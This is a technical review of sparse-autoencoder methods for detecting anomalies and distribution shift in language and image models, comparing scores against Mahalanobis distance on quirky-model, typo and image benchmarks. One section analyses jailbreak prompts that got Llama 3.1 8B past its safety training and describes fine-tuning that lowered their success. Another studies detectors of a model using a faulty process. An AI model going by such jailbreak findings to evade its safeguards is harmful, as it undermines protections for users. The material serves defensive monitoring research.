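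Better reconstruction of ordinary text doesn't guarantee better detection, though. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, warns that a flexible autoencoder may reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well too. With no limit on its active features, an SAE can even reconstruct every input perfectly. In the earlier example, positive combinations of the three directions reach every point in the plane, so the error would always be zero without that limit.

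Something new may also appear as an unfamiliar combination of familiar features. For example, features for drug dosages and for cake recipes could both be common in normal data but almost never active together. A more ambitious version would look at circuits, the ways features in one layer affect features in later ones. This comes closest to detecting a change of process, but it works only if the features are the units the model computes with. It might also fail if someone designs an anomaly to preserve the usual combinations.

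A third possibility is to separate learning the codebook from defining what is normal. Researchers could train the SAE on all their data, including untrusted data that may contain anomalies, and then use only the trusted data to record how the features normally behave. They would not need to know which untrusted examples were anomalous. But the anomaly would still have to occur often enough for the SAE to learn a feature for it. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data, SAEs recovered mostly the common directions, so an SAE could easily fail to learn a behaviour that occurs once in a million examples.

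### Counting unseen features

The simplest score uses this separation directly. Run the trusted data through the model and the SAE, and let T be the set of features that are active at least once. For a new case, count the active features outside T:

U(x) = number of features i with zᵢ(x) > 0 and i not in T

Johnston and colleagues call this the "L0 distance". They used SAEs trained on the base models, before fine-tuning taught those models to answer differently for Alice-like and Bob-like names. The SAEs therefore couldn't contain features for anything the fine-tuning created, which is the situation the objection describes.

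The count is useful only if the SAE was trained on broader data than the trusted set. If it were trained only on the trusted data, nearly all its working features would be in T, and the count would almost always be zero.

It also needs many trusted examples. Suppose 2,000 features are each active on 0.1 per cent of normal cases. The probability that a given one of them is inactive on all of 1,000 trusted examples is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so about 735 features will be outside T by chance. A new normal case will then activate an average of 0.74 "unseen" features. With 10,000 trusted examples, the average falls below 0.0001.

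With enough data, the count detects new content well, but it can't distinguish a harmless new topic from a new way of reaching an answer. It doesn't measure how strongly a feature activates, which familiar features are missing or which ones occur together. A new direction that the SAE doesn't represent adds nothing to the count.

### Diagonal Mahalanobis distance

Johnston and colleagues also tried a version of Mahalanobis distance that treats every feature as independent of the others. If mᵢ and vᵢ are the mean and variance of feature i on trusted data, the squared distance is

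D²(z) = (z₁ − m₁)²/v₁ + … + (zₙ − mₙ)²/vₙ

The detector is called "diagonal" because its covariance matrix keeps only the variances on the diagonal. For 16,384 features, the detector estimates only 32,768 numbers, far fewer than a full covariance matrix would require.

The distance gives rare features a large weight when they appear. Suppose a feature is either off or at strength 1, and is on in a fraction p of trusted cases. Its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p), so it adds (1 − p)²/(p(1 − p)) = (1 − p)/p to the score when it is on and p/(1 − p) when it is off. A feature that is on in 30 per cent of trusted cases adds about 2.3 when it appears, while one that is on in 0.1 per cent adds 999. A few rare features can therefore add more to the score than all the others combined. The absence of a common feature also raises the score, since a feature that is on in 99 per cent of trusted cases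 adds 99 when it is off.

The formula is undefined for the features that the unseen count relies on. A feature that is off in every trusted case has zero mean and zero variance. If it comes on in a new case, its term is a positive number divided by zero, and if it stays off, its term is zero divided by zero. Dropping such features discards the clearest evidence of new content. Adding a small constant to each variance keeps them, but the choice of constant determines how much they count. At strength 1, an unseen feature adds 100 if the constant is 0.01 and 10,000 if it is 0.0001. Johnston and colleagues give no rule for these cases in their methods section, although the rule could easily decide the ranking.

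### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues combine reconstruction error with the rarity of the active features in a single number, which they call the energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + z₁ log((1 − p₁)/p₁) + … + zₙ log((1 − pₙ)/pₙ)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is the fraction of those data on which feature i is active. With natural logarithms, a feature at strength 1 adds log(0.999/0.001), or about 6.9, if it is active on 0.1 per cent of cases, and log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, if it is active on 30 per cent. The diagonal distance gives the same two features 999 and 2.3. Taking logarithms of those values means that rare features still count for more but are less likely to dominate. A feature with a rate of zero would still add infinity, but if a detector counts no appearances in a million cases as half an appearance, the feature adds only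 about 14.5.

Suresh and colleagues justify the score by description length. If an input needs many features and still leaves a large error, it takes many bits to describe, which suggests that it was improbable under the training distribution. The argument is sound for the presence of features. Suppose that features come on independently, and let aᵢ be 1 if feature i is on and 0 if it is off. The negative log probability of the whole pattern is

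−[log(1 − p₁) + … + log(1 − pₙ)] + a₁ log((1 − p₁)/p₁) + … + aₙ log((1 − pₙ)/pₙ)

The part in square brackets is the same for every input, so only the remaining part affects how inputs are ranked. That remaining part is the feature part of the energy score with aᵢ in place of zᵢ.

A true code length would therefore use only the presence of each feature. If it included strength, it would add a term for how unusual that strength is for that feature. If strength is a multiplier instead, the 30 per cent feature at strength 10 adds 8.5, even if 10 is its normal strength, which is more than the 0.1 per cent feature adds at strength 1. For a feature that is active more than half the time, the logarithm is negative, so a stronger activation makes the input appear more normal.

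It is also unclear how much each part contributes to the score. Suresh and colleagues say the scaling makes the two parts comparable. But if s is the median of the same squared error, the error term is below 1 for half of the training tokens, while the mean score on clean stories was about 528. Nearly all of that score then came from the features, unless a few tokens had enormous errors or the code scales the error differently from the formula.

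This score also differs from the other two in taking the rates pᵢ from the SAE's training data rather than from a trusted set for a particular task. Suppose that the trusted data contain only addition problems and the new case activates a feature for emotional language, which would be very unusual in an addition problem. If that feature is active on 30 per cent of the training text, it adds only 0.85 to the score at strength 1. Estimating pᵢ on trusted data would fix this but would require many more trusted examples.

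Suresh and colleagues use only SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, because their energy score relies on the number of active features being free to vary. A top-k SAE fixes that number in advance, so it can't respond to an unusual token by activating more features, which is much of what the score is meant to measure. Rare features can still replace common ones, the error can still rise, and the number of distinct features across a whole text can still grow. That last number also grows with the length of the text, so Suresh and colleagues used typos that left the length unchanged.

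Suresh and colleagues turn the score into an alarm by measuring how many standard deviations it lies above its mean on the training data. They found that the best threshold depended on the type and severity of the shift. A detector for unknown anomalies would have to set its threshold without that information.

### What each score misses

A small example makes the scores easier to compare. Suppose that exactly one of features A and B is on in every normal case, and each is on half the time. Feature C is on in 1 per cent of cases and feature D in 99 per cent, independently of the others. These rates are the same in the trusted data and the SAE's training data. Feature E is on in 0.1 per cent of the training data but never in the trusted data. All features have strength 1 when on. In the starting case, only A and D are on. The table shows how each score changes when one thing about this case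 changes, with the reconstruction error held constant except in the last row.

| Change | Unseen-feature count | Diagonal Mahalanobis (squared) | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E comes on | +1 | Infinite, or 0 if the detector drops E | +6.9 |
| C comes on | 0 | +99 | +4.6 |
| D goes off | 0 | +99 | +4.6 |
| D becomes three times as strong | 0 | +408 | −9.2 |
| B comes on as well as A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
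| Squared error rises by three times its median | 0 | 0 | +3 |

The row for B shows the most difficult case for SAE-based detection. A and B never occur together in normal data, so the features are familiar but their combination is not. None of the three scores changes, because each adds up the features one at a time. These scores can detect an odd combination only if it also brings in rare features, changes the strengths of features or raises the error.

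A full covariance matrix would detect it easily. In normal cases the strengths of A and B always sum to 1, so their sum has no variance, and a sum of 2 is infinitely far from normal. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance doesn't depend on the basis, so if the five feature directions are linearly independent, the older method of computing it on raw activations also detects this example, which every feature score misses.

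Scoring pairs of features directly would also work, but it is most useful for common features. Two independent features that are each active on 0.1 per cent of examples will both be active on about one example in a million. A trusted set of 10,000 examples will almost certainly not include one, so a pair may seem new only because the set is small.

The energy score and Mahalanobis distance on raw activations seem to measure different things when the shift is mild. Suresh and colleagues compared them on data that included clean samples and samples with typos in 20 per cent of words, and found a correlation of −0.07. The correlation rose to 0.66 when typos affected 80 per cent of words, probably because a severe enough disturbance affects most aspects of an activation at once.

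None of these scores shows what kind of shift has occurred. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which uses a top-k SAE, distinguishes covariate shift, a change in the inputs that occur, from semantic shift, a change in the labels that go with them. Either kind of shift could activate the same previously unseen feature.

### What else raises reconstruction error

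A direction that no feature represents can show up only in the reconstruction error, which only the energy score uses. But SAEs also leave substantial errors on ordinary text, and a detector has to distinguish the new direction from those.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this background in SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear regression to predict the squared size of the error on each token from the original activation. It explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variation for most SAEs. A second regression, which predicted the whole error vector, explained 15 to 72 per cent. The errors also fall largely on the same tokens in small and large SAEs. A detector that compares every token with one overall median will therefore keep flagging the tokens that SAEs consistently reconstruct poorly.

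To see how much of the error comes from missing features, Engels and colleagues looked at how it changes as codebooks grow. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted the fraction of variance left unexplained by an SAE with W features as

0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

For a million features, this gives about 0.220. Only the second part, about 0.034, shrinks as the codebook grows, and Engels and colleagues attribute it to features that the SAE has not yet learned. A linear map of the activation can predict another 0.064, but this part would remain however large the codebook became. The last 0.122 is nonlinear error, which no linear map of the activation predicts. Missing features therefore account for about 15 per cent of the error on ordinary text. This split assumes that the trends continue beyond the largest SAEs they tested. If most of the error does have other causes, the reply that poor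 reconstruction is a sign of a missing feature looks much weaker.

The nonlinear error seems to be different in kind from the linear error. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each type of error, the one trained on nonlinear error reconstructed its target less well and produced features that were harder to interpret. A more powerful method of choosing the active features hardly reduced the nonlinear error. Both types of error harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear error isn't irrelevant noise that a detector can ignore.

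Structure left in an SAE's error has several possible causes. Shi and colleagues separate structure that doesn't suit a sparse codebook, such as concepts that are active nearly all the time, from failures to fit the codebook well. The training penalty is another cause. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions under which a real feature can remain in the error of an optimally trained SAE. Roughly, this happens when representing the feature would increase the L1 penalty more than it would reduce the reconstruction loss.

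An SAE reconstructs even the features it represents with some error. As the earlier calculation showed, the L1 penalty makes each active feature too weak by λ/2. If the active features are perpendicular, each adds λ²/4 to the squared error. With λ = 0.2, the squared error is 0.2 for 20 active features and 0.4 for 40, even when the codebook contains every feature in the input. The two parts of the energy score therefore overlap, because having more active features can by itself raise the error.

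A high headline score for the SAE is no guarantee of a low background. In many models, a few numbers in the activations of certain tokens are so large that most of the variance lies along a single principal direction. Delisle and Tan show how these massive activations hide errors elsewhere. If a fraction w of the variance lies along that direction and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the fraction left unexplained in the remaining directions is

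overall unexplained fraction / (1 − w)

In GPT-2, the main direction accounts for 97 per cent of the total variance (w = 0.97). The SAE leaves only about 0.4 per cent of the total unexplained, but this is about 13 per cent of the variance outside the main direction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an SAE that explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance left 33 per cent of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Across the models tested, this unexplained share ranged from 12 to 33 per cent.

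Massive activations could also distort the other half of the energy score, since the features that rebuild them may need very large strengths. Leaving out the first token is easy but doesn't always work. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the main direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7 per cent. Delisle and Tan instead remove the main direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error in the remaining directions by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5 per cent in the other models they tested.

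Reconstruction error can also be low when the SAE's code is wrong. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example with three concepts at strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two point in opposite directions and mostly cancel, and the SAE's code is (0.5, 0.2, 0). This code reconstructs the activation exactly, even though it makes the second concept much too weak and omits the third. If those two concepts never occurred together in normal data, the input would be unusual, but its reconstruction error would still be zero.

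A detector could correct for some of the background by using the regularities that Engels and colleagues found. A regression fitted on trusted data would predict the error for each activation, and the detector would score only the excess. This would remove false alarms from tokens that are always hard to reconstruct, but it needs a lot of data. Engels and colleagues fitted their regressions on 150,000 activations with fewer than 5,000 dimensions each, whereas Johnston and colleagues describe their datasets as small compared with the dimension of the data. The regression may also be least reliable on true anomalies, because their activations are unlike any it was fitted on.

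## Do features detect shifts better than raw activations do?

SAE features do not consistently detect shifts better than raw activations do. In tests by EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, detectors built on SAE features and on raw activations were about equally good at identifying when a language model followed a faulty rule. An SAE-based score did somewhat better than Mahalanobis distance at detecting misspelled text. Among classifiers trained on labelled examples, those that used raw activations usually handled new kinds of input better than those that used SAE features.

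### The quirky-model tests

The EleutherAI tests used the Alice-and-Bob design described earlier, in which a model learns to answer correctly for some names and to apply a faulty rule of thumb for others. Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.1 separately on each dataset. The trusted data contained only the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the sixteen Alice-like names. The test data contained the hardest quarter, with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. A good detector therefore had to treat new names and harder questions as normal but still flag use of the faulty rule.

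They tried SAE features only on Llama, and scored them with the unseen-feature count and the diagonal Mahalanobis distance. For raw activations they used the full Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor. In simplified form, the local outlier factor is the average distance from a new activation to its nearest trusted examples, divided by the average distance from those examples to their own nearest neighbours. Normal activations score about 1. An activation 4 units from examples that lie 2 units apart scores 2, while one 2 units from examples that lie 0.1 units apart scores 20. This method doesn't assume that the trusted activations form a single cloud, so it would catch the anomaly at the centre of a ring that Mahalanobis distance misses.

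The first column of results below gives the mean AUROCs that Johnston and colleagues report for Llama. The other columns are averages of their results for individual datasets.

| Detector | All ten datasets | Five arithmetic datasets | Five other datasets | Seven on which Llama learned the quirk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, Mahalanobis | 0.741 | 0.993 | 0.489 | 0.857 |
| Raw activations, local outlier factor | 0.762 | 0.967 | 0.556 | 0.843 |
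| SAE, diagonal Mahalanobis | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.460 | 0.843 |
| SAE, unseen-feature count | 0.737 | 0.997 | 0.477 | 0.846 |

All four detectors were close to perfect on arithmetic and close to guessing on everything else, which covered city populations, hemispheres, sentiment, science questions and whether one sentence follows from another. The overall mean of about 0.74 therefore doesn't reflect any detector's performance on any single dataset. On the science questions, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.365, so it tended to rate the correct Alice-like answers as more anomalous than the faulty ones. In that dataset, the correct answer is nearly always "true" for easy questions and "false" for hard ones.

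On three of the five non-arithmetic datasets (science, hemisphere and sentence inference), Llama never learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name, so there was nothing to detect. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded cases like these, but their reported means match the averages over all ten datasets. (They also give two different lists of the failures, one of which omits sentence inference, but EleutherAI's progress update on the project supports the list that includes it.) The local outlier factor has the highest mean over all ten datasets, but only because of the three with no quirk to find. Over the other seven, Mahalanobis distance on raw activations is slightly ahead, and all four detectors are within 0.014 of one another.

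In the two remaining cases, populations and sentiment, Llama learned the quirk but the detectors still failed. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.491 and 0.541, and the two SAE scores were between 0.43 and 0.49.

These datasets could hardly have shown a difference between features and activations, so the results don't establish that the two are equally good. On arithmetic there was almost no room for improvement, and on the other tasks every method failed. An advantage for either would be easiest to see on a task of intermediate difficulty, but Llama was not tested on one.

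### Which layers, and whose SAE

The SAE detectors also covered fewer layers than the raw-activation detectors. They used top-k SAEs trained on the base model, before fine-tuning, at only two of Llama's 32 layers (23 and 29). This difference in layers makes some of the detailed results misleading. On modular addition, for example, the average single-layer AUROC was 0.980 for the diagonal distance on SAE features and 0.956 for the unseen-feature count, but 0.867 for Mahalanobis distance on raw activations.

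Most of the SAEs' apparent advantage probably comes from the use of late layers. EleutherAI also tested a normalising flow (a trained, reversible function that maps activations to a simpler distribution) at the same two layers as the SAEs. Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output scored 0.954 on modular addition, and EleutherAI could not distinguish its performance from that of raw activations at those layers.

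The flow and raw activations scored almost the same. This is more surprising than it would be for a linear change of basis, because a flow could have changed every score.

The flow results also show why a detector's definition of normal should come from trusted data. Johnston and colleagues first scored each activation by its improbability under the distribution the flow had learned from the base model, which gave a mean AUROC of 0.581. When they instead fitted a mean and covariance to the flow's output on trusted data, the mean AUROC rose to 0.737. The energy score may have the same weakness as the first method, because it takes its feature rates from the SAE's training data.

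An SAE trained on the fine-tuned model might have done better, because it could have learned features that fine-tuning created. Training it on text with both kinds of name would be the arrangement discussed earlier, where the codebook is learned from all the data but normal is defined using only trusted data.

### Did the detectors find the faulty rule?

A high AUROC in these tests doesn't prove that a detector found faulty reasoning. Mistral never learned the quirk on modular addition, yet the local outlier factor on its raw activations reached an AUROC of 0.999 on that task. Mistral may have learned which names belonged together without changing its answers to match, and the detector may have detected the names.

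A second result suggests the same thing. On some questions, Bob's faulty rule happens to give the right answer, so Alice's and Bob's answers agree. A detector of wrong answers should do worse on these questions, but on Llama both detectors did slightly better. The unseen-feature count scored 0.747 where the answers agree and 0.715 where they disagree, and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.750 and 0.712. Both detectors may be responding to names or to the character in the prompt. But a good mechanistic anomaly detector would also do well on these questions, because a model that gets the right answer by a faulty rule is still using the wrong process. The results don't show which explanation is right.

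The distance between the two kinds of prompt in activation space was the best predictor of a detector's success. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the average Alice activation and the average Bob activation by the total variance of the activations. They found no detector that did well where this ratio was below 0.01, meaning that the distance between the averages was less than a tenth of the activations' typical spread. Few did badly where it was above 0.1, and the main exception was the science questions. EleutherAI reports a similar S-shaped relationship, though detectors on a few layers of Mistral did fairly well despite a low ratio. Llama had lower ratios than Mistral, which may be why detection was harder on Llama, the more capable model. Calculating the ratio requires examples of the anomaly, so it can't be used to decide in advance whether to trust a detector.

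Weak quirks only partly explain the low ratios. Llama was less quirky than Mistral on the non-arithmetic tasks, but EleutherAI describes it as still unambiguously quirky on some datasets where detection failed, most clearly on sentiment. The researchers found these results discouraging enough to make this line of work a lower priority.

### Detectors based on effects

Johnston and colleagues also built detectors from estimates of how each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) affects the model's answer. They estimated how the gap between the scores for "Yes" and "No" would change if they replaced a head's output with its average. To avoid running the model again for every head, they used a gradient-based approximation called attribution patching. They then used the estimated effects instead of the activations as input to a Mahalanobis or local-outlier detector.

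On average, these detectors did no better than activations on Llama, with mean AUROCs of 0.639 and 0.730. But they succeeded and failed on partly different datasets and layers than activations did. Across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of one attribution-based detector had a correlation of 0.60 with those of Mahalanobis distance on activations, compared with 0.99 for the unseen-feature count.

The difference was sometimes large. On sentence inference with Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.513 on activations and 0.957 on attributions. On sentiment with Llama, a related method estimated how far changes in earlier layers could mislead a small classifier that predicts the model's answers. It scored 0.741, while both SAE scores were below 0.5. Cases where attributions beat chance and activations didn't were also much more common than the reverse. A change of process may therefore alter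 which components affect the answer, even when the activations look ordinary. But simply joining the two kinds of measurement didn't improve the results.

The largest gain for Llama came from using extra data. Quantum entropy, applied to raw activations, scored 0.791. This method rescales the activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction, then finds the principal directions along which a mixed, unlabelled set varies more than the trusted set. It needs many anomalies in that set to detect them, so it can't catch the first one. But its score shows that principal directions are useful for more than computing a Mahalanobis distance.

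### Typos and changes of style

The best evidence for an SAE-based score comes from misspelled text. For the typo experiment described earlier, Suresh and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The model reads one character at a time, so a typo can't change how the text divides into tokens. The researchers made the typos by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing letters with nearby ones on the keyboard or changing capitalisation.

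The number of distinct active features rose by nearly 30 per cent when every word had a typo, but the energy score changed less. Its mean rose by about 8 per cent, from 527.9 for the clean text to 568.7 for text with typos in half the words.

The table compares the other scores directly with Mahalanobis distance, using each score's AUROC for separating clean samples from misspelled ones. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty.

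| Score | Typos in 20 per cent of words | Typos in 80 per cent of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

When there were few typos, the energy score misranked about 18 per cent of pairs and Mahalanobis distance about 24 per cent. That is a useful improvement if it holds up elsewhere, and unlike the quirky-model tests, this one left room for a difference. However, a nearest-neighbour or local-outlier detector might have matched the energy score using the same raw activations as Mahalanobis distance, so the result doesn't show that the codebook was necessary.

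The energy score also doesn't show what has changed. Without any added typos, text by Shakespeare had a mean score of 600.4 and more modern poetry had a mean of 558.0. A detector with a single threshold couldn't distinguish correctly spelled Shakespeare from a badly misspelled children's story.

The score barely changed when Suresh and colleagues trained three more SAEs from different random starting points, even though such SAEs learn partly different features. Scores from different layers also mostly flagged the same samples as unusual. A detector may therefore be reliable even when the labels of its individual features are not. The score separated normal text from text with typos less clearly on Llama 3.1 8B. With typos in 80 per cent of words, the mean score rose from 771.8 to 858.9, but the two distributions overlapped more than on the small model. Llama was trained on far more misspelled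 text, so typos are less unusual for it.

A higher alarm threshold flags fewer clean samples but misses more shifted ones. For the small model, with typos in 80 per cent of words, a threshold two standard deviations above the training mean flagged 99.8 per cent of the misspelled samples and 2.3 per cent of the clean ones. At three standard deviations, it flagged 88.6 per cent of the misspelled samples and 0.2 per cent of the clean ones.

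Suresh and colleagues then added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent with typos in 5 per cent of words, and the number of active features rose as typos became more frequent. They repeated the test on a version of MMLU designed to exclude questions that models may have seen in training. Accuracy on this version fell less, from 53.7 to 46.3 per cent, even with typos in 75 per cent of words, and the number of active features rose by up to about 10 per cent.

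Accuracy falls as the number of active features rises, but both depend on the number of typos. To show that extra active features predict mistakes, a study would need to compare questions with the same number of typos and check whether Llama fails more often on those that activate more features.

### Two correlations that seem to disagree

Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between an SAE-based detector and Mahalanobis distance, and concluded that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions. Suresh and colleagues found a correlation of −0.07 between their energy score and Mahalanobis distance, and concluded that their score captures something different. Both figures can be correct because each study compared Mahalanobis distance with a different score.

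In the quirky-model tests, each data point is a detector's AUROC on one dataset at one layer, so a high correlation means the two detectors succeed on the same tasks. In the typo tests, each data point is a single piece of text, and a low correlation means the two scores don't rank the same texts as the most unusual.

Two detectors can have identical AUROCs and still disagree about individual cases. Suppose one detector scores two anomalies 4 and 2 and two normal cases 3 and 1. The other scores the same anomalies 2 and 4 and the same normal cases 1 and 3. Each ranks three of the four anomaly–normal pairs correctly, so both have an AUROC of 0.75, but their scores correlate at −0.6.

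Across Llama's ten datasets, the overall AUROCs of the unseen-feature count and Mahalanobis distance have a correlation of about 0.99, mainly because both detectors do well on arithmetic and badly on everything else. Among the five non-arithmetic datasets, the correlation is only about 0.47, though five datasets are too few to estimate it well. The high overall correlation therefore can't show that the detectors make the same distinctions.

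As noted earlier, the correlation between individual texts rose to 0.66 when typos affected 80 per cent of words. Much of this rise would occur even if the two scores had nothing in common apart from being higher on misspelled text. Suppose that half the samples are misspelled, that both scores are normally distributed, and that the scores are unrelated among clean samples and among misspelled ones. If typos raise the two scores by d₁ and d₂ standard deviations, their correlation over all the samples is

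d₁d₂ / √((4 + d₁²)(4 + d₂²))

The AUROCs in the table above correspond to shifts on the two measures of about 1.27 and 1.01 standard deviations for the mild typos, and 4.37 and 2.96 for the severe ones. From these shifts, the formula gives correlations of about 0.24 for the mild typos and 0.75 for the severe ones. Both measured correlations are lower, as would happen if, among texts with the same number of typos, those that score high on one measure tended to score low on the other.

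If so, combining the scores should improve detection. On the same assumptions, the best combination would reach an AUROC of about 0.87 on the mild typos, compared with 0.815 for the energy score alone. This would be easy to test. It might fail, as combining attributions and activations did in the quirky-model tests, but if it worked, it would be better evidence for SAE features than narrowly outperforming Mahalanobis distance.

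The energy score was also better than Mahalanobis distance at finding texts the model could learn from, at least for typos. Suresh and colleagues sorted misspelled texts into ten groups by score and fine-tuned the small model on each group separately. The highest-scoring group gave a final loss 2.9 per cent below that of the lowest-scoring group when they sorted by energy, and 1.6 per cent below when they sorted by Mahalanobis distance.

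### Successful and failed jailbreaks

Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, are a more interesting case than typos because they change what the model does as well as its input. Suresh and colleagues gave 9,938 jailbreak prompts to Llama 3.1 8B and had another language model judge the responses. Llama complied with 4,571 and refused the other 5,367. Because both groups contain only attempted jailbreaks, comparing them removes some of the difference between ordinary and adversarial text.

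They recorded the features active on the last token of each prompt, before Llama began to answer, and selected the 100 features that correlated most strongly with jailbreak success. On average, 10.2 of these were active in successful jailbreaks and 5.3 in failed ones.

Some gap was guaranteed because the features were chosen for their correlation with success. With 65,536 features in the SAE, some would correlate with success by chance. Even if none were truly related to success, the 100 most correlated over 9,938 prompts would show a gap of about 1.7, assuming that features are independent and equally common. The measured gap of 4.9 is well above that, so some of the features probably track success. It is harder to say how large the gap would be on new prompts.

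It is also unclear what the features represent. Suresh and colleagues argue that they represent distracting concepts that prevent the model from recognising a harmful request. Some requests in the dataset are much milder than others, such as a successful prompt that asks for the vaccination history of an invented John Doe. If Llama complies more often with mild requests, features for mild topics would correlate with success without helping to cause it.

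Counting active features gives a weaker but less circular test. Successful jailbreaks activated more features overall. A one-class classifier, which learns a boundary around normal examples only, classified 67.8 per cent of prompts correctly using the number of extra features, compared with 54 per cent for always guessing that a jailbreak had failed. Without a matching result for raw activations, this shows only that the number of features helps predict success.

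### Training the features back to normal

Suresh and colleagues also tried to correct the shift by fine-tuning small additions to Llama's attention layers. They aimed to give the features at layer 19 the same strengths on successful jailbreaks as they had on average on failed ones. The method worked well, although the reported figures need careful interpretation.

After fine-tuning, the model complied with 7 per cent of the 1,988 test prompts, down from 46 per cent, a reduction of about 85 per cent. Suresh and colleagues also describe this as converting 93 per cent of adversarial prompts to rejections, but 93 per cent is the total share rejected after fine-tuning, and the model already rejected 54 per cent before. They report that 90.39 per cent of the originally successful jailbreaks no longer worked, which would leave about 88 successes, but 7 per cent of all the test prompts is about 139.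 Both figures can be correct only if the fine-tuned model complied with around 50 prompts that the original model had refused. The size of the training set is also inconsistent, because its 8,012 prompts and the 1,988 test prompts add up to 10,000, not 9,938.

None of this changes the main result. The improvement also didn't come from refusing everything. The model refused 3.0 per cent of harmless requests that look harmful, down from 3.5 per cent, and its accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.09 percentage points.

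It is less clear that the codebook is responsible for the result. The average state before a refusal partly reflects that the model is about to refuse, so training a model towards that state should produce refusals whether it is described with SAE features or raw activations. Repeating the training with the average raw activation as the target would show whether the features matter.

A similar question arises about Suresh and colleagues' experiment with Spoken-SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages that a speech-recognition system has transcribed with errors. They trained Llama to give each faulty transcript the average features of clean text. Its exact-match accuracy on 5,351 test questions rose from 49.45 to 58.33 per cent, close to the original model's 59.97 per cent on clean passages.

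But accuracy on clean passages also rose, to 67.88 per cent, and the gap between clean and faulty text narrowed only from 10.5 percentage points to 9.6. Very little of the improvement therefore came from undoing the shift. The training may have taught the model something about the task, such as how to phrase an answer to match the expected one exactly.

### Results on images

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, from July 2026, reports better results than Mahalanobis distance, but only for images. It tests two classifiers trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes: ViT-B/16, a transformer, and ResNet-50, an older type of network. The method trains top-k SAEs on several layers and records the average sparse code for each class. For a new image, it measures the cosine similarity between the image's code and the average code for the class the classifier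 predicts, then averages this similarity over the layers. It flags the image as unusual if the result is low.

On eight datasets with unfamiliar content, the new method had a mean AUROC of 0.924 on the transformer, compared with 0.894 for Mahalanobis distance, the best of the seven other methods. On ResNet-50 it was only slightly ahead of the next-best method, at 0.896 to 0.893.

The gains on the transformer came mostly from images that look nothing like ImageNet photographs, such as handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, medical scans and close-ups of textures. On the two datasets designed to be hardest, the method did about as well as the best alternative (0.726 for both on one dataset, and 0.873 against 0.872 on the other). On ResNet-50, it did clearly worse on the harder of the two, scoring 0.643 against 0.725. A change in how a language model answers a familiar kind of question is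 more like these difficult cases than like giving a photo classifier a handwritten digit.

Two aspects of the method also make it hard to credit the codebook for the advantage. First, the method combines several layers, and adding those layers to a nearest-neighbour detector on raw activations improved that detector by even more. Second, its codes are not very sparse. The SAEs for the transformer have 2,048 features, of which 128 or 384 are active at once, and performance kept improving until about 448 were active. If sparsity caused the advantage, we would expect codes with fewer active features to do better.

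The features partly explained the alarms. GPT-5.5 labelled each feature from the ImageNet images that activated it most, then judged whether the active features' labels fitted each test image. Labels fitted ImageNet images more often than unfamiliar ones, especially in later layers. This is partly expected, because labels written for ImageNet photographs may include none that suit a medical scan.

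Applying the method to a language model would require a substitute for the classes. The two possible answers to a true-or-false question could serve as the classes, but an open-ended conversation has nothing comparable.

### Classifiers trained with labels

Researchers have compared features and raw activations more thoroughly in probing, where they have labelled examples of what they want to find. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from a model's activations or features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly on Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes used the features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared these with probes on raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and regression on the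 activations' principal components.

They tested whether adding SAE probes to the standard methods would improve performance. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and then measured it on separate test data. With plenty of data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no overall benefit when data were scarce or the classes were unequal in size. When some labels were wrong, SAE probes did no better on average than logistic regression.

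Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on data that differed from their training data. They changed the language of the text in three tasks, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in three more, and used existing difficult versions of two others. SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression.

An SAE probe for the phrase "living room" could rely on a single feature that had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations. The feature wasn't active on the French phrase at all, and in 15 other languages it was never as active as in English. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the data that produced it but omitted the feature's dependence on language. Removing features that a language model judged irrelevant helped a little on two of three tasks, but the probes still did much worse on shifted data.

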